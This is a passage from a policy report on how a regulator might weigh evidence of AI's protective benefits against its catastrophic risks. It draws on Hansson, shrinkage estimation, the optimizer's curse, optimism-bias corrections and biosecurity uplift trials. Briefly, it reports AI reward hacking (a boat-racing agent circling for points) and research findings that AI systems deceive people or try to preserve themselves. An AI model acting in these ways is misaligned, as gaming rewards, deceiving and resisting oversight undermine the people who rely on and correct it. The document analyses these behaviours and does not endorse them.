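Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone who had measured commits and assumed that releases rose by the same percentage would have overestimated the gain in releases sixfold.

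Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-written code (*X*) and human review (*H*) matter equally, and that both start at 1. With that elasticity, finished output is:

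(½ × *X*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because reviewers cannot keep up.

The study also followed new apps in four online stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, but the data don't show which.

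Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not hold outside software. Vaccines differ from software because one good vaccine, rather than 30% more of them, may be enough to stop a pandemic. But that vaccine would still have to go through trials, factories and clinics, where people do most of the work.

### Checking the opposite claim

For some claims, nobody can put a sensible number on any step. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found many such claims in the debate about nanotechnology, where enthusiasts promised an end to major diseases and critics feared machines that would replace the human race. He noticed that each side saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

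Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls an argument a *mere possibility argument* if it recommends or rejects an action only because the action can lead to a certain result. Two examples are "AI can end pandemics, so we should build it" and "AI can end humanity, so we should not build it." People can invent such arguments without limit, because almost any action could start a chain of events that ends in war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

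The *test of alternative effects* asks whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Some critics feared that armies would use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. Hansson replies that states could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. A model that can design vaccines might also help someone design a pathogen. If the regulator has no reason to think either effect is more plausible or more important, neither possibility can settle whether to release the model.

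The *test of alternative causes* is whether the result is just as plausible without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology would divide those who had it from those who did not, but Hansson answers that this could happen with any useful new technology. A warning that an AI model could explain how to make a poison is weak if a library book explains it equally well. Anyone giving the warning has to show *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have.

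When an argument fails one of these tests, that does not prove the opposite conclusion. If two opposing effects are equally plausible and equally important, they cancel out. A regulator who has good evidence that one effect is more likely should rely on that evidence rather than the tests.

Hansson accepts some arguments from mere possibility. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, someone should warn him that it might be loaded, even without any reason to think it is. Hansson finds a similar warning much weaker as an argument against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to diseased organs. The devices might prove toxic years later, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. Most decisions about advanced AI resemble the drug devices more than the pistol, because refusing may mean losing a benefit.

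### Separable benefits

The test of alternative causes also applies to benefits. Supporters of nanotechnology said it could make fresh water from seawater cheaply. Hansson objects that nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else. Without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, the hope of cheap fresh water was a reason to fund research in general.

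Protecting against pandemics may likewise not require releasing a general model. A specialised program might design vaccines but lack a general model's other abilities. A developer could give its model to vaccine laboratories and withhold it from the public. Governments could stockpile masks and improve ventilation without any AI, or wait a few years for a safer model.

The decision's benefit includes only the protection that the alternatives would not provide. If the vaccine chain would have a 16% chance of success with the general model and a 12% chance with a specialised program, only the difference of four percentage points counts towards the general model's benefit. This lowers that benefit from a reduction in catastrophic risk of about 0.3 percentage points to one of 0.08.

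A developer may object that nobody is building the specialised program. If the regulator is just predicting what will happen after the release, she should count an alternative only to the extent that she expects someone to pursue it. If she can require or pay for the alternative herself, she should compare it directly with the release. In either case, she has to use the same baseline for the danger.

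### Five grades of evidence

Once the regulator has the steps, she can grade the evidence for each. The scale below is specific to this report, not an established standard. It runs from arguments about what could happen to measurements of what has happened.

| Grade | A protective benefit | An added danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argued possibility | AI could design a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic | AI could help criminals shut down hospitals |
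| 2. Forecast | Experts estimate the chance that it will | Experts estimate how many such attacks will succeed |
| 3. Laboratory result | The vaccine blocks the virus in cells | A model breaks into a test network |
| 4. Controlled trial or field measurement | The vaccine protects volunteers | Criminals who use the model break into more real networks |
| 5. Measured effect on the outcome | Fewer people die in an epidemic because of the vaccine | More patients die because of the attacks |

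A claim about the final outcome is only as well supported as its weakest necessary step. The developer might have a grade 3 result for its vaccine design, but if it can only guess whether governments would distribute the vaccine, its claim about pandemics is still a forecast.

The difference between grades 3 and 4 has mattered for tools already meant to protect people. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes software that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was very accurate in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Toronto used another program to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, yet wrong predictions led the city to keep beaches open on 64% of the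 days when the water was unsafe.

A high grade does not mean a large effect. For example, Demirer and colleagues' figures on app use, which are closer to the final outcome than their count of commits, show no gain. A low grade does not make a claim improbable, since something can happen before anyone has had a chance to measure it. Any reduction to an estimate because its evidence is weak is calculated separately.

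Forecasts rank above arguments because people can check a forecast against events. This advantage is small for a forecast that runs to 2070, because nobody can score it for decades. Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly".

### Why harm is easier to show

If a model breaks into a test network once, the regulator knows it can do so. But one success isn't enough to show that a model protects people, because the regulator also needs to know what would have happened without it. For example, an outbreak that dies down after a hospital installs an AI warning system might have died down anyway.

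Protection also depends on many institutions doing their jobs, while an attacker may need to find only one weakness. If a hundred independent groups each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. In such cases, harm is both more likely than protection and easier to show.

Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure directly whether AI prevents them. In the running example, the risk of a catastrophic pandemic is about 0.2% a year. The chance of twenty years without one is 96%, and it would be 98% if AI halved the risk. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from twenty quiet years about whether the AI worked. She would have to rely on smaller outbreaks, where doctors can compare places that used the system with places that did not.

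Part of the difference may come from what people choose to measure, since researchers who look mainly for danger will mostly find evidence of danger. Developers routinely test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons. They less often test whether a model helps a health service stop an outbreak faster. Academic work can be uneven too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, set AI's benefits aside in one paper.

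So before the regulator counts a lack of evidence against a claimed benefit, she should ask whether anyone has run a test that could have detected the benefit. For instance, health services could hold outbreak drills with and without the model and compare how soon staff notice the first cases.

She should be just as careful with a demonstration of danger, which usually shows only the first step toward harm. For a model that breaks into a test network to cause a catastrophe, criminals would still have to obtain the model, real defenders would have to fail and the damage would have to spread. It would be inconsistent to multiply the probabilities of four steps for the vaccine and then treat one laboratory result as proof of a catastrophe.

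### The claim that the danger is the speculative side

Some critics think the claims about AI's risks have the weaker evidence. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wrote in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, his December 2023 statement to a United States Senate forum, that people often predict the end of humanity "with minimal or no data". He warned that such fears could lead to bad regulation and distract from immediate problems such as cyberattacks.

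The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee drew a similar contrast in May 2025. It described the harms of automated decision systems, which score or rank people, as concrete and common. It called the risks of the most advanced models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but added that the consequences could be catastrophic or even existential.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the researcher Rose Hadshar made a more detailed assessment, examining the separate steps in the argument that AI systems will acquire harmful goals and seek power. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. In one example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that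 earned more points.

The evidence for later steps was much weaker. Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its designers' wishes, although strong theoretical arguments and some formal proofs suggested that this could happen. She interviewed six existential risk researchers and no sceptics. Most of the six called the evidence at least somewhat speculative or uncertain. She concluded that nobody should be very confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

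The regulator can grade these claims separately.

| Claim | Best evidence in these reviews | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision software treats some people unfairly | A study of a health-care algorithm that rated Black patients as less sick than equally ill white patients | 4 |
| AI systems exploit badly specified goals | More than 70 recorded examples, most of them in games and other simple settings | 3, with some at 4 |
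| AI systems deceive people or try to preserve themselves | Findings by safety researchers that the California committee cited in 2025 | 3 |
| AI will permanently disempower humanity | Theoretical arguments and forecasts such as Carlsmith's | 2 |

Casado was therefore right that predictions of human extinction rest on weak evidence. The documented harms do not raise the grade of those predictions, because a biased hospital algorithm is almost no evidence of whether AI will take over the world. But the grades can change quickly. Hadshar's review describes what was public in October 2023, so anyone using it now has to check what AI systems have done since.

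Casado also argues that open-source AI is safer because many people can inspect the code and find its flaws, and that American leadership in AI protects national security. His statement includes no measurements of either effect, so both claims get grade 1, below the forecasts he criticises.

Both also face Hansson's test of alternative effects. Attackers can read open code as easily as defenders can. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that the urge to beat China at AI could feed an arms race and make war more likely, though they too argue only that this is possible. Until someone has evidence about which effect is stronger, the regulator has no reason to subtract Casado's security benefit from the added risk.

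## How large a discount to apply

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 50% chance happen half the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose such a forecaster gives an AI model a 50% chance of halving the risk from pandemics. A regulator who cuts the figure to 25% because the future is uncertain will expect 25 of every hundred such forecasts to come true, but 50 will. The objection that a discount counts the same doubt twice therefore applies in full to calibrated probabilities, which need no further cut.

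The objection still holds when the evidence is weak, because a calibrated forecaster has already adjusted the probability to account for that. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes this view but finds it unsatisfactory, arguing that people should hesitate more over an action when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it, even if the probability is the same. That may be sensible, since further research is more likely to change a shaky 50% estimate than a solid one. But this is a reason to wait for the research rather than to cut the estimate to 25%.

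Few claims about AI and catastrophe come from forecasters with demonstrated calibration on such questions, because catastrophes are too rare to score them on. An estimate should be discounted when it is noisy and its author has not allowed for the noise, when somebody picked it because it was high, or when its source tends to err in one direction. The size of the discount depends on which of these problems the estimate has.

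### Shrinking a noisy estimate

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging five stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the average score, to every beer's real ones. The average score at the time was 3.66, so the same method would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

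*Shrinkage* applies this idea to any noisy estimate, moving it towards what was expected beforehand, by more the noisier it is. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula is:

Adjusted estimate = prior + *w* × (claim − prior)

*w* = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

The *prior* is the average value the regulator would expect for claims of this kind before seeing this one. The *spread* is how far true values usually fall from that average, and the *error* is how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. Both are standard deviations, so about two-thirds of true values lie within one spread of the prior, and about two-thirds of estimates lie within one error of the truth. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to write up the mathematics.

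Suppose a developer claims AI will remove 80% of a danger, with an error of 30 percentage points. The regulator had expected new technologies to remove about 10% of such a danger, with a spread of 10 points. The weight on the developer's claim, *w*, is then 10² ÷ (10² + 30²) = 0.1, and the adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (80 − 10) = 17%.

A better-tested measure can rank above the AI system once both claims are adjusted. If a programme to improve ventilation is claimed to remove only 30% of the same danger, but with an error of 5 points, its adjusted estimate is 26%. The regulator would have ranked the AI system higher if she had compared the unadjusted claims.

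A fixed discount, such as counting a quarter of every benefit, is a poor substitute for the formula. With the same prior and the same error of 30 points, the formula reduces a claim of 80% by nearly four-fifths, reduces a claim of 20% only to 11%, and raises a claim of 5% to 9.5%. Karnofsky objects to multiplying estimates by 10% or 20% to be safe, because the right cut depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are.

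More evidence reduces the discount. If four independent studies each estimate the share at 80% with an error of 30 points, their combined error is 15 points and the adjusted estimate rises to about 32%. The studies must be independent because combining them does not reduce an error they share. For example, four forecasts may all wrongly assume that governments will distribute a vaccine. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, adds that repeated observations of one step can reduce overall uncertainty only so far while the other steps remain uncertain.

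The same reply explains how double counting can recur. The formula treats the claim as a raw reading of the evidence, but the developer may have already applied a prior. If he started with the raw 80%, applied the regulator's own prior and reported 17%, she should accept the 17%. Shrinking it again would give her 10.7%. Even a developer who only ignored arguments that seemed too good to be true has made part of the adjustment. Before applying the formula, the regulator therefore has to ask how the developer arrived at the figure.

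### The same formula applied to AI risk

Many estimates of the danger from AI are also noisy and come from arguments rather than measurements, so they need the same treatment. Suppose a researcher argues that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, with an error of 10 percentage points. If the regulator's prior was 1% with a spread of 1 point, the formula gives 1.2%. If the prior was 5% with a spread of 10 points, the formula gives 12.5%.

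| Estimate | Claim | Error (points) | Prior | Spread (points) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of another danger that AI removes | 80% | 30 | 10% | 10 | 17% |
| AI risk, with a narrow prior | 20% | 10 | 1% | 1 | 1.2% |
| AI risk, with a wide prior | 20% | 10 | 5% | 10 | 12.5% |

These figures can reverse a decision. Suppose the other dangers add up to eight percentage points over the same period. Taken at face value, the claims imply that AI adds 20 points of risk and removes 6.4, a net increase of 13.6. After shrinkage with the narrow prior, AI adds 1.2 points and removes about 1.4, so building it makes people slightly safer, by about 0.2 points. With the wide prior, the net increase is about 11 points. Shrinkage does not favour caution by itself, but a regulator who shrinks only the benefits biases the result against building AI.

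The choice of prior matters more here than the researcher's argument. Someone who groups AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, may start near 1%, while someone who groups it with the arrival of a more capable species, as when humans reached continents full of large animals, will start much higher. Karnofsky admits the right comparison group is often debatable. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky recalls that the site's rankings changed dramatically when it appeared to lower the number.

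The spread in cost-effectiveness matters as much as the average. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, assumed that a published estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5% of those treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, then calculated the cost per life saved for a typical one. When he assumed that the middle 95% of such charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost was about $4,500. With a factor of ten, it was about $260. Barry thought this explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, another charity evaluator.

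Karnofsky prefers to state his intuition openly when he cannot justify a formal prior, because a rough formula may leave out most of what he knows. He concedes that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants. A regulator who must defend her decision in public is better off writing down two or three priors that reasonable people hold and showing the result for each.

### Where the normal distribution misleads

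A normal prior with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point assigns a 16% probability to the risk of catastrophe being negative, even though a risk can't be below zero. But the share of another danger that AI removes can be negative, because AI might make that danger worse.

The more serious problem is at the high end, where a normal distribution falls extremely fast. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the claim lies ten standard deviations above the prior's mean. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* calculates that such a prior makes a true value that high about 10²² times less likely than an average one. The 20% risk in the table lies nineteen standard deviations above the narrow prior's mean, which makes it about 10⁷⁸ times less likely, so someone who chooses that prior has almost ruled out a 20% risk before hearing any argument for it.

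Karnofsky uses the same property to dismiss extravagant promises. He considers a claim so rough that its typical error is as large as the claim itself. If the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of one, a claim of *X* has an adjusted value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so above 1, larger unsupported claims count for less. This adjustment would prevent a developer from winning the argument by claiming an enormous benefit, as was possible in the life-extension calculations.

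However, this result assumes that values follow a bell curve. Many quantities instead follow a *log-normal* distribution, in which values differ by multiples and a few are far larger than the rest. Those few raise the average above the middle value, by a factor of 1.65 in the example in the reply to Karnofsky. In a comment on the 2011 post, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but thought neither distribution suited claims about tiny chances of vast effects.

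Some claims about AI are close to all-or-nothing, and the reply to Karnofsky suggests modelling efforts against existential risk that way. Suppose AI will remove either 80% of a danger or none of it, and the regulator gives the 80% one chance in eight. Her prior average is again 10%, but the spread is now about 26 points. If the claim has an error of 30 points, an estimate of 80% is about 35 times as likely when AI works as when it does not. Her odds move from 7 to 1 against to 5 to 1 in favour, and the expected share of the danger removed is 67%. A normal prior with the same average and spread would give 41%.

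Karnofsky answered that he had never thought priors ruled out a high enough estimate. He and his critics agreed that a possible vast gain neither disqualifies an action nor shows that it is good. The lesson for a regulator is to check what her prior implies about extreme cases before using it.

### Choosing the claim that looks best

A developer may estimate the benefits of a dozen ways a model could protect people and put the one with the highest estimate in the application. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why that option will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be one that is too high.

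Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. Their first published figures for the average disappointment were too low because of a mistake in their model. The table gives the corrected figures from *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), in units of the typical error in an estimate.

| Gap between the options' true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
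|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The curse is strongest when the options are equally good, because chance alone then determines which one looks best. If three protective uses of AI would each remove the same share of a danger, and each estimate has an error of 30 points, the use with the highest estimate will look about 25 points better than it is. With ten uses, the overestimate is about 46 points. A regulator should therefore ask a developer how many possible benefits it examined before choosing the one it presents.

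The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse inflates the estimate of what a decision is worth, but doesn't mean the decision was bad. He compares it with the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has often underestimated its costs. But when some options are much more uncertain than others, as with the AI and ventilation claims above, the highest estimate may belong to the wrong option.

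Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate before choosing among them. If the prior is right, the winner's adjusted value is no longer too high on average, so a further discount for selection would be double counting. Comparing options without numbers doesn't avoid the curse. Coverage Critic (2019), a website that discusses the curse in charitable giving, notes that informal comparisons also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

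The curse affects warnings as well. If a researcher imagines ten ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, estimates the probability of each and publishes the most alarming estimate, that estimate will probably be too high. Adding up all ten estimates avoids this particular error.

### Correcting for optimism

Shrinkage deals with errors that are equally likely to go either way. Gelman (2017) warns that the formula assumes no bias, an assumption he calls "just about never correct", though acceptable as an approximation when the error is large. The warning matters most for claims that look precise. With the regulator's usual prior, a study estimate of 80% for AI's protective effect, with an error of 5 points, shrinks to 66%. If the study's design could have shifted the result by 20 points in either direction, the combined error is about 21 points and the estimate drops to 23%.

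When a bias usually goes in one direction, the best way to estimate its size is to look at how similar claims turned out in the past. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg developed a method for this called *reference-class forecasting*, building on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A planner finds completed projects like the new one, works out how far their forecasts differed from the results, and adjusts the new forecast by a similar amount, without needing to know why the earlier forecasts were wrong.

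*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast, and roads 20% more. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues later found that new railways attracted only about half the predicted passengers. Forecasters' errors about benefits were at least as large as their errors about costs.

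The British government has required this kind of correction for more than twenty years. Before 2003, officials discounted future costs and benefits at 6% a year, a rate that in practice often included an unstated allowance for optimism. The 2003 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, the government's manual for assessing public spending, lowered the rate to 3.5% and introduced an explicit correction for optimism. Officials could then see how much of a cut came from valuing the future less and how much came from distrusting the forecast.

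HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* takes its ranges for the correction from the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of large public projects.

| Type of project | Added to the cost | Added to the time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
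| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

The largest corrections are for new equipment, which is probably the category closest to AI. The table covers only cost and time, but HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current edition, also tells officials to lower their estimates of benefits. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* says officials should use the general percentages only when they have no better data of their own.

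Such corrections can work. In a note on rail projects, the UK government reports that costs rose by only 7% on average between project stages when its corrections and contingency allowances were in place. It also warns against reading a 20% optimism bias as a 20% budget shortfall, because planners may already have set money aside for surprises. This is the same double-counting problem, but here officials can check the answer.

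A regulator can often reach a decision without knowing the exact correction. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an imaginary project, Willow, which costs £2 million to set up and has a net value of about £580,000. The net value falls to zero if the set-up cost reaches £2.58 million, a rise of 29%. Willow is still worth doing after the largest correction for a standard building, 24%, but a correction of 44% for a standard civil engineering project makes it a loss.

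The break-even share, which is one half in the running example, allows the same comparison for AI. A shortfall like the one Flyvbjerg found for railway passengers would eliminate the entire margin. If the developer also underestimated the danger, smaller errors would be enough to do so. For example, multiplying the added risk by 1.41 and dividing the benefit by 1.41 brings both to about 1.4 points.

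Railways are a poor reference class for the prevention of catastrophes, and nobody has a large sample of completed AI projects that promised to prevent one. The regulator can look instead for earlier cases in which people sought permission to do dangerous work because it would protect the public. If she uses those cases to set her prior, she should not also use them to discount the claim for bias, because that would lower the estimate twice.

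### Earlier promises of protection

Some of the closest cases come from virus research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such experiments are a form of *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The scientists said their results would show health agencies which mutations to watch for in wild birds and help them prepare vaccines. Critics feared an altered virus could escape and start the pandemic the work was meant to prevent.

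In October 2014, the United States government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, delivered in 2016, estimated the risks with numbers but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other.

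Gryphon found some real benefits. For instance, vaccine makers use flu strains that scientists have altered to grow better in production. The promised help with surveillance was more limited, because countries tested too few animals, often too slowly, and a mutation that mattered in one strain might not matter in another. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a new review process for the riskiest experiments.

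Defenders of the research argued that it had helped. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote in 2014 that they were already using such findings to judge which bird flu strains posed the greatest threat. Others said the findings had influenced which strains they chose for candidate vaccines. These are effects on the work of health agencies, several steps away from preventing a pandemic. But critics cannot treat the absence of a prevented pandemic as proof that the research failed, because none of the strains in question has caused a pandemic.

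Virus-hunting programmes promised to find dangerous viruses in animals before they reached people. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran one called PREDICT from 2009 to 2020 for about $200 million. Its teams found around a thousand previously unknown viruses but gave no warning of Covid-19. In 2018 the biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued in *Nature* that such surveys could not predict pandemics, because animals carry too many viruses and scientists know too little about which ones can spread among people. They advised governments to watch for infections in people instead.

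PREDICT's defenders point to the thousands of people it trained and the laboratories it strengthened in about 30 countries. A Thai laboratory that had worked with the programme helped identify the first Covid-19 case outside China, in January 2020. This is a protective benefit, but governments could get most of it by training laboratory staff, without sending anyone to collect viruses from bats.

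In 2021 USAID began a successor, DEEP VZN, with a budget of $125 million over five years. USAID expected it to find between 8,000 and 12,000 new viruses. Critics such as the biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that an attacker could use a public list of the most dangerous ones. USAID ended the programme in 2023, long before it could meet its targets. The cancellation shows that officials and members of Congress had come to doubt that the benefits justified the risks, but it is not evidence of whether the programme would have delivered those benefits.

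In both of the longer-running cases, the researchers did the technical work they had promised. The ferret experiments succeeded, and the searches for new viruses found them. The weakness was in the later steps of turning that knowledge into protection. For AI, this suggests lowering the estimates for those later steps before doubting that the model will work.

The record is too short to support a percentage, and it is also skewed, because people remember these programmes for the controversy they caused. Genetic engineering is a more favourable case. Biologists held back some experiments in 1974 for fear of creating dangerous organisms, then resumed under safety rules. By 1986 the technology had produced human insulin made by bacteria and a hepatitis B vaccine, without the disaster that some had feared. A regulator who considered only PREDICT and the ferret experiments would arrive at a larger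 discount than one who also included this case.

### What developers want and what they have said

AI developers have reasons to overrate protective benefits. They need revenue to pay for computers and staff, and their shareholders get richer if the company grows. A release that makes the world safer is also easier to defend, to regulators and to themselves, than one that only makes money.

Häggström rules out ignorance as an explanation for why the leading companies keep going. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Häggström suggests four motives instead:

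- If one company does not build advanced AI, another will.
- Each company believes that humanity will be better off if it gets there before the others.
- The companies have a culture of confidence that they can solve the safety problems in time.
- They face short-term pressure from the market.

He supports the second motive with the industry's history. People founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and later founded Anthropic and xAI because they distrusted OpenAI. Like Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, this motive includes a protective claim, but the founders cannot all be right that they are the safest.

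In a later essay, Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, though he calls speculation about other people's psychology fraught. The regulator does not need to settle the question. She can infer from a motive the direction in which an estimate may be wrong, but she still has to look at the record to judge by how much.

AI developers publish warnings about their own products, which is some evidence against the view that they simply play down danger. Häggström commends Amodei for his courage in speaking so openly about risk in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In September 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators whatever others did, but did not promise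 to slow down alone.

Anthropic's warnings are some evidence that its estimates of added risk are not simply marketing, because a company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to tell customers that its industry might kill them. A sceptic could argue that warnings also advertise how powerful a product is, and that a coordinated slowdown could protect companies that already have a lead. The warnings are much weaker evidence about Anthropic's estimates of protective benefits, which it can overstate while being frank about the danger.

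Forecasters other than developers have sometimes misjudged how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. A regulator who had automatically halved every developer's forecast of AI capabilities might have made her own forecasts less accurate.

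She should therefore judge optimism about capability separately from optimism about social effects. A developer can be right that a model will soon design vaccines but wrong that hospitals will have them in time. In software, AI tools have increased coding activity far more than releases. The institute's finding is about capability, so it doesn't support a promise that AI will reduce the number of wars. If models improve faster than she expected, she also has to reconsider the added risk, because more capable models may be more dangerous.

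### Biases on the other side

Critics of AI have interests too. Someone who has built a career on the danger from AI would lose standing, and perhaps funding, if the danger turned out to be small. Journalists give more space to a forecast of extinction than to one of modest harm. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its risks, so agreement among risk researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among people who began with different views.

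The regulator should examine a critic's reference class as closely as a developer's, since an estimate of AI risk will be low if someone counts only false alarms about new technologies and high if they count only disasters. The regulator can ask both sides to name their comparison cases before they see the results and to explain any they leave out.

Her own position may bias her as well. The public will know to blame her if she approves a model that causes a disaster, but nobody will find out if she blocks one that would have stopped a pandemic. She can guard against this by asking a colleague to correct the figures for risk and benefit without telling him which organisation supplied them.

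## Pandemics

The developer in the running example expected its model to remove one percentage point of pandemic risk over twenty years. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for at least as much attention to AI's uses in defending against disease as to the threat it poses. A regulator who wants to check the one-point estimate can now draw on a randomised trial, a developer's tests of its own model, two surveys of forecasters and the first results from vaccines designed with AI.

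### Beginners in the laboratory

Early warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons relied on written tests and paper plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed that research and called it new, often speculative, or limited in its methods. In the summer of 2025 a team tested beginners in a real laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

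Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did slightly better on individual tasks, with a higher success rate on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all the tasks. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore modestly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

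The trial does not rule out that AI helps beginners. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold gain on a typical task.

This is grade 4 evidence on the five-grade scale, and it covers only beginners' skill at laboratory work. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models and users are both improving. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners in 2025 needed demonstrations more than written advice.

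### Experts with a newer model

Trained biologists may gain more from AI than beginners, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) describes tests with such people. It covers two versions of one model. Fable 5 is available to the public and has filters that block advanced biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

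Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judges that the model cannot yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest sign of danger came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist produced better plans than all three specialist teams. The judges estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

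A developer could cite the same exercise as evidence of a protective benefit. That argument fails Hansson's test of alternative effects, because a model that replaces scarce expertise in defence may also replace it in attack. The exercise is limited evidence of benefit or risk, since the judges estimated the time saved, no team worked without AI for comparison, and nobody tried the plans on living plants.

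Other tests were more reassuring. Five teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. The model seldom produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it often went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons was low but higher than for any previous model, a judgement about planning rather than a measurement of attacks.

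### What forecasters expect

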